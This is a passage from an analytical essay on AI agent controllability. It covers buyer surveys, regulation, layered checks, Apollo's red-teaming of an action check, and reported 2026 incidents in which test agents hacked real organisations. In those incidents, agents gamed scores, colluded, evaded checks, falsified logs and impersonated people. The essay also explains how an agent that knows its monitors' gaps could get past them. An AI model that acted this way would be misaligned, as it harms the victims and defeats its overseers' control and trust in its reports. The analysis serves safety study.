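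Sales apparently kept growing. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September. The later figure came from unnamed sources, OpenAI has not confirmed it, and the two reports may have measured different things. OpenAI's revenue also includes subscriptions from people who never use an agent. But if sales grew by even a small part of the reported increase, customers as a whole did not punish OpenAI by leaving.

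Both trends could be real, because a company can buy more from OpenAI while requiring its own staff to approve more of what the agents do. The billing company might restore approval for changes to the live service and still pay for twice as many coding sessions. The evidence for the controllability argument is therefore mixed. Buyers did want more control, if VentureBeat's figures are right, but they supplied it themselves, and the seller whose agents had misbehaved lost little or nothing.

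Other disappointments also had little effect on spending. In a survey by the communications company Sinch, 74% of large enterprises had rolled back an AI agent, yet 98% were increasing their investment in AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. Some companies abandon agents for reasons unrelated to safety. The software company SnapLogic reported in *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) that 54% of 1,000 IT decision-makers had dropped AI projects because their business value was unclear.

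### Oversight that the law or an insurer requires

A company may keep a person in charge of an AI system because it wants control or because the law requires it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to design each system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Companies that use these systems will have to appoint competent people with the authority to do this. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone can repay a loan.

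Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. But it does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Companies that answered surveys in the summer of 2026 therefore did not yet have to follow Article 14, although some may have been preparing for it. The billing agent probably would not count as high-risk if it only repaired invoices, but it could if it also decided which customers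 were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

In some places, health law requires human oversight regardless of what buyers want. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. An insurer that wrongly refuses treatment saves money while the patient suffers the harm, so it has less commercial reason to check refusals carefully than society would want.

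Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Help Net Security that UK financial regulators, through their rules for senior managers, and the Australian financial regulator APRA both expect a named person to answer for what AI does. This gives that person a reason to insist on human approval of the AI's actions, even though the rules don't prescribe it. Executives in other industries also expect to be held responsible. In Workato's survey, three quarters thought IT leaders would take the blame if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, and nearly a quarter thought a serious public incident would cost them their jobs.

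Even ordinary code review is partly an obligation. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must maintain controls over their financial reporting, and auditors commonly check whether someone other than the author approved a change to a system that records revenue. A listed company that requires a colleague to approve changes to its billing service may do so as much for its auditors as for its customers.

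Insurers can impose oversight too. Many policies that cover payment fraud require staff to confirm a change of bank details by telephone before they send money. If the billing company lets an agent pay suppliers and the agent accepts new bank details from an email, the insurer may refuse the claim. Insurers can also exclude harm arising from generative AI, using optional wording introduced in January 2026 by Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers. An exclusion leaves a company with losses that the insurer would otherwise have paid, which makes supervising its agents more valuable even though the company gets no discount for doing it well.

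Managers often experience these requirements as an obstacle, though they evidently still want control, only faster. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). In Avanade's survey, 87% wanted faster approval for AI projects, and 91% of those also wanted more effective controls.

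### Card payments and medical treatment

Finance has high stakes, but AI already acts alone in parts of it. When a customer taps a bank card, a fraud-detection system typically decides within a fraction of a second whether to allow the payment, and no employee sees most of these decisions. These systems are much narrower than coding agents. The payments add up to enormous sums, but each one is usually small, a customer can retry a payment that was wrongly blocked, and the bank can often recover or refund a fraudulent one. The bank also bears much of the loss, and customers in a shop can't wait minutes for approval. EU lawmakers made a similar distinction when they classed AI that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk but exempted fraud detection.

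In medicine, AI systems draft notes, suggest diagnoses and mark suspicious areas on scans, but people still make most decisions about treatment. A wrong prescription can irreversibly harm the patient, and a doctor usually has minutes to think. Retrieving patients' records, the clearest medical example in Anthropic's table, scored much higher than cryptocurrency trading on risk and much lower on autonomy.

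The type of mistake matters more than the sector. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and produces a screening result without a specialist interpreting the images. It does one task, its makers had to show how often it was right, and a patient who tests positive goes to an eye doctor. A health system can accept this tool and still refuse to let an AI choose the treatment.

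### How long the caution lasts

When the stakes are high, buyers can require a human decision for each action of certain kinds, such as payments, contracts and changes to live systems. High stakes seem to do little to shorten the stretches of reading, drafting and editing that an agent does between those decisions. No published study has measured how many actions agents take between human decisions at different levels of risk, so the size of the effect is unknown.

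The limited comparisons over time suggest that companies are extending agents' permissions. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes by themselves. A year later, 41% of respondents in EY's survey let agents make or approve material decisions, but this requires much less trust, so the difference greatly overstates the change. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders surveyed expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people providing oversight.

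Better controls may lead buyers to delegate high-stakes work sooner. EY found that 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them. Of these, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. EY cautions that this is only a correlation, and companies that trusted agents may have invested in controls because they already planned to delegate more. Still, the finding is consistent with buyers replacing one form of control with another as the stakes rise.

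Other companies delegate first and plan to add controls later. In Illumio's survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Nandakumara said companies mean to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

Higher stakes should lead buyers to require approval for longer, but not permanently. If a review costs $0.75 and catches 13.6% of mistakes, the rate for Anthropic's testers, and a mistake loses the whole sum, then reviewing a $1,000 refund costs more than it saves once the agent gets fewer than about one in 180 wrong. For a $100,000 payment, the threshold is about one in 18,000.

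A company will rarely have enough experience to know that its agent gets fewer than one in 18,000 payments wrong. To be 95% confident of that, it would have to see about 54,000 payments without a mistake. At 50 such payments a month, that would take 90 years, and the company would replace the agent's model long before then. If it drops approval after two years without a mistake, it will have seen 1,200 payments, which is enough to rule out, with the same confidence, an error rate above about one in 400.

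## Control against accidents and control against an AI that works against it

A company can use two years of payments without a mistake to estimate how often its agent errs by chance. But that record is a poor guide to how an agent will act if it behaves well only until it has something to gain by misbehaving.

Safety engineers deal with accidents like a stuck valve. They work out how often each part fails and add protection until a dangerous combination of failures is rare enough. Security engineers deal with burglars, fraudsters and hackers, who look for the weakest point and choose their moment. A burglar may wait for a night when the alarm is broken, whereas a valve is no more likely to stick on that night than on any other.

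Accident control works against errors that a system isn't trying to hide or repeat, while adversarial control would work even if the system were trying to defeat it. Buyers of AI agents have obvious reasons to pay for accident control. But the controllability argument also depends on adversarial control, unless more capable AI can be relied on never to work against its users.

### What three layers of checks are worth

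Suppose the billing company checks every change its agent makes with automated tests, a second AI model and a colleague's review. Each check misses 10% of errors, and the misses are independent, so an error that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Of 10,000 errors, the tests miss 1,000, the AI model misses 100 of those, and the colleague misses ten of those, so 0.1% of errors reach customers.

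An agent that wanted to get a harmful change through, and knew what each check misses, would make only changes that all three miss. It would succeed every time, even though the checks are as good as before. The 0.1% is the chance that an accidental error gets past all three checks, so it doesn't apply to an agent that picks changes they miss.

If the company improves each check so that it misses only 5% of errors, random errors get through one-eighth as often (0.0125% of the time). The agent that knows the gap can still get through unless the improvement closes the gap completely. A company that tracks its errors would therefore see an excellent return on its spending, even if its control against such an agent had not improved.

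Real adversaries rarely know that much. Against one that has to guess, the value of the layers depends on how many tries it gets. It would have a 0.1% chance of success if the company stopped it after one failure, and a 63% chance if it got 1,000 independent tries.

An agent that isn't hostile can still make repeated attempts to get past a control if it keeps trying different routes around an obstacle.

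### Apollo Research's attacks on the action check

Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a test of this kind on the automated action check in Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The three sets of attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo showed Anthropic several attacks that had got through, and Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen.

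The new check caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This comparison includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the check, so it makes the new check look somewhat better than it is.

How often an attacker could try depends on auto mode's pauses, which come after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

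1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%

With a stop after three blocks, it is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%.

| Chance that at least one attack gets through | Check that misses 12% | Check that misses 7% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 12% | 7% |
| Stop after three blocks | 32% | 20% |
| Stop after 20 blocks | 92% | 77% |

The stopping rule makes far more difference than the better check. A rule like this takes almost no effort to add, but it interrupts the long unattended sessions that buyers want.

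These percentages are illustrative and don't estimate the danger to a Claude Code user. Anthropic describes the attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use. The attempts also wouldn't be independent. An agent that repeated the same command would probably be refused again, while one that learned from each refusal could succeed more often than the table shows.

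The 20% figure also holds only if the attempts end when auto mode pauses, but the pause passes the decision to the developer. If she approved the next attack as readily as Anthropic's paid testers approved dangerous commands, the overall chance would be about 89%. She should do much better, because three blocks in a row give her a reason for suspicion that the testers never had. But the rule works as adversarial control only if she treats the pause as a warning rather than one more request to clear.

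### Three disclosures in the summer of 2026

In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute reported that AI agents had attacked real organisations while being tested on their hacking skills. In each case the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers get, to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet but let them download software through a shared internal service. The agents used that service to communicate, then found a flaw in it that let them reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems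 and downloaded four private collections of its code.

OpenAI had a chance to stop this earlier. On 27 June, its monitoring detected suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared service, and took the service offline. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving one another messages on the replacement. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) described several such warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own models on 20 July, after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and announced the break-in.

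Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, across three incidents, Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so they did not have to defeat a barrier to get online. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

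The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but he refused. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI stopped the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual outgoing traffic.

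The three cases differ as tests of containment. OpenAI's barrier failed, Anthropic's was missing, and AISI had not put one between its agents and the public. AISI's agents never tried to break out of the sandbox that protected its other systems, so the incident is no evidence that the sandbox would have contained them. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

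### Accident, test score or opposition

Anthropic's cases come closest to accidents. The models were told to break into a fictional company and wrongly assured that everything within reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as people intend. That description fits one case better than the others. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded from misleading clues that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model, an internal research version, stopped when it worked out that the company was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions against inferring a trend from three models in three different situations.

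The OpenAI agents mainly wanted a better test score. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the program that would score their work. The agents expected this program to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI ran no such check. They had already found a way to produce passing answers, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

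Many of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. A genie that misunderstands a wish causes an accident, but these agents had not misunderstood their task.

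Some of the evidence suggests that agents work against oversight. METR found that agents often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, and that many wanted to falsify the record of their own actions. In about 1,300 transcripts, it found three to six cases where an agent considered whether to alert a person, and none of those agents did. At AISI, when people publicly challenged the agent that was impersonating others, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

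Yet METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people, and OpenAI also found little evidence of this. One agent declined to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. Some agents knowingly ruined their own runs to gather information for the others. Neither an AI bent on its own survival nor one that cared only about its own score would do that.

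The agents' pursuit of a score, along with an unexpected loyalty to other agents, explains more of this behaviour than a wish to escape human control does. But their motive made little difference to what the defences had to withstand. The agents looked for weak points, tried again when they failed, shared what they learned and disguised some of what they did. OpenAI therefore needed adversarial control to contain them, even if none of them was hostile.

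The evidence on motive is also weaker than it looks. METR's team had six days on site and more material than it could read, so it relied on AI analysts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR concedes it would have struggled to tell whether that model was misleading it. The team found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions, and it could not rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different runs, but if METR is right about its transcripts, investigators were judging the agents' honesty partly from records the agents could alter.

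One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The July evidence can't settle that forecast about future models. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Why ordinary buyers might stop at accident control

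The buyer can count wrong refunds from complaints, corrections and the accounts, but she has no such data on an AI's tendency to work against her in circumstances that haven't yet arisen. As with the rare disasters discussed earlier, she would estimate the expected loss at zero if she relied on the billing company's own records.

The incidents give it little reason to revise that estimate. They happened in tests of hacking skill, and none of OpenAI's customers lost data. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. OpenAI also repeated its test with the instructions and surrounding software that its coding product uses, and in preliminary results the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of what it had been. A buyer could reasonably conclude that the product she uses is not the system that attacked Hugging Face. VentureBeat's surveys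 suggest that some buyers did become more cautious, but they responded by restoring approval requirements, which mostly protect against accidents.

If the developers underrated the danger, we can hardly expect customers to judge it better. OpenAI's staff had evidence of agents misusing the shared service on 27 June and let the test continue.

### Why they already pay for some adversarial control

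Some of the precautions companies already take against human criminals also worked against AI agents in the summer. In the AISI case, the volunteer who rejected the malicious code was following ordinary good practice. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the public software registry's security systems removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour.

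Within an hour, though, 15 systems had run the package, including one that belonged to a security company. AISI says the margin was narrow in several of its cases and depended on human vigilance. Attackers also got into Hugging Face, which presumably had better security than most billing companies.

Prompt injection gives buyers a more direct reason to pay. A hijacked agent works against its user with all its skill and all the access she gave it. Controls that limit what a hijacked agent can do will also limit an agent with harmful aims of its own. Anthropic advertises such controls. The check in its auto mode now has a category of actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders, that it should never approve even if the user asks. To take one of these actions, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Companies can add their own prohibitions. Anthropic also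 paid for outside testers to attack its product and published the results in a post meant to persuade customers.

But much of the protection against prompt injection works by keeping hostile instructions away from the agent, or by training the model to ignore them. Neither helps if the model itself is the problem. As models get better at ignoring hostile instructions, buyers will have less reason to pay for the controls that would help in that case. Claude models already resisted nearly all of Trajectory Labs' attacks without the action check, so a buyer who worried only about hackers might decide she didn't need it.

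### Which controls would still hold

The controls that buyers already fund vary greatly in how much they depend on the AI's cooperation.

| Control | Main reason buyers pay for it | Would it hold if the AI worked against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access rights | Criminals and mistakes | Yes, if software outside the agent enforces them |
| Sandbox | Mistakes and hijacked agents | Yes, unless something the agent can reach has a flaw |
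| Off-site backups | Equipment failure | Yes for deleted data, no for leaked data |
| Action check by a second model | Fewer interruptions, prompt injection | Partly, and less with every attempt it permits |
| Tests and pull-request review | Defects | Partly, since reviewers already miss honest defects that pass the tests |
| Logs and alarms | Audits and intruders | Only if the agent can't alter them and somebody responds |
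| Written instructions, and agents that stop to ask | Misunderstandings | No |

A company that buys access limits and sandboxes to guard against clumsy agents and criminals also gets most of their benefit against an uncooperative AI, which makes them the best value among controls. How much of that benefit it gets depends on details that matter less for preventing accidents. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, which would have contained a faulty program, but they all shared one service that had a flaw. OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network limits around its riskier tests so that one flaw doesn't defeat both, just as a chemical plant gives its shutdown system its own sensors. A billing company whose sandbox has never failed would have trouble justifying the cost of a second one.

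Using one AI model to check another resembles a rule that banks apply to their staff, in which one employee enters a large payment and another releases it. The rule works because two employees seldom conspire, and because both could go to prison if they did. The threat of prison doesn't apply to AI models, and in July hundreds of copies of one model cooperated without being instructed to, often writing that they wanted to help their "peers". A company that has one model review another of the same family assumes that the reviewer won't cooperate with the model it is checking. Some evidence supports this assumption. OpenAI ran its Auto-review system on records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But the reviewer was reading old records, and the agents that made them had not been trying to get its cooperation.

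The usefulness of an alarm depends on the response to it. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. It now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This standard is adversarial because it gives the agent no benefit of the doubt, and expensive because every unexplained alarm interrupts work. Within a month, OpenAI apparently fell short of it by letting the September training run continue for hours after an alert.

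Instructions had the largest effect of any control that OpenAI measured, and they take little effort to add. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, and Anthropic had set no limits on where its models could search, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of those incidents too. A company that wants to prevent the most incidents this year would be right to start with instructions. But the hundredfold improvement depends on the model following its instructions, and it would disappear if the model stopped following them.
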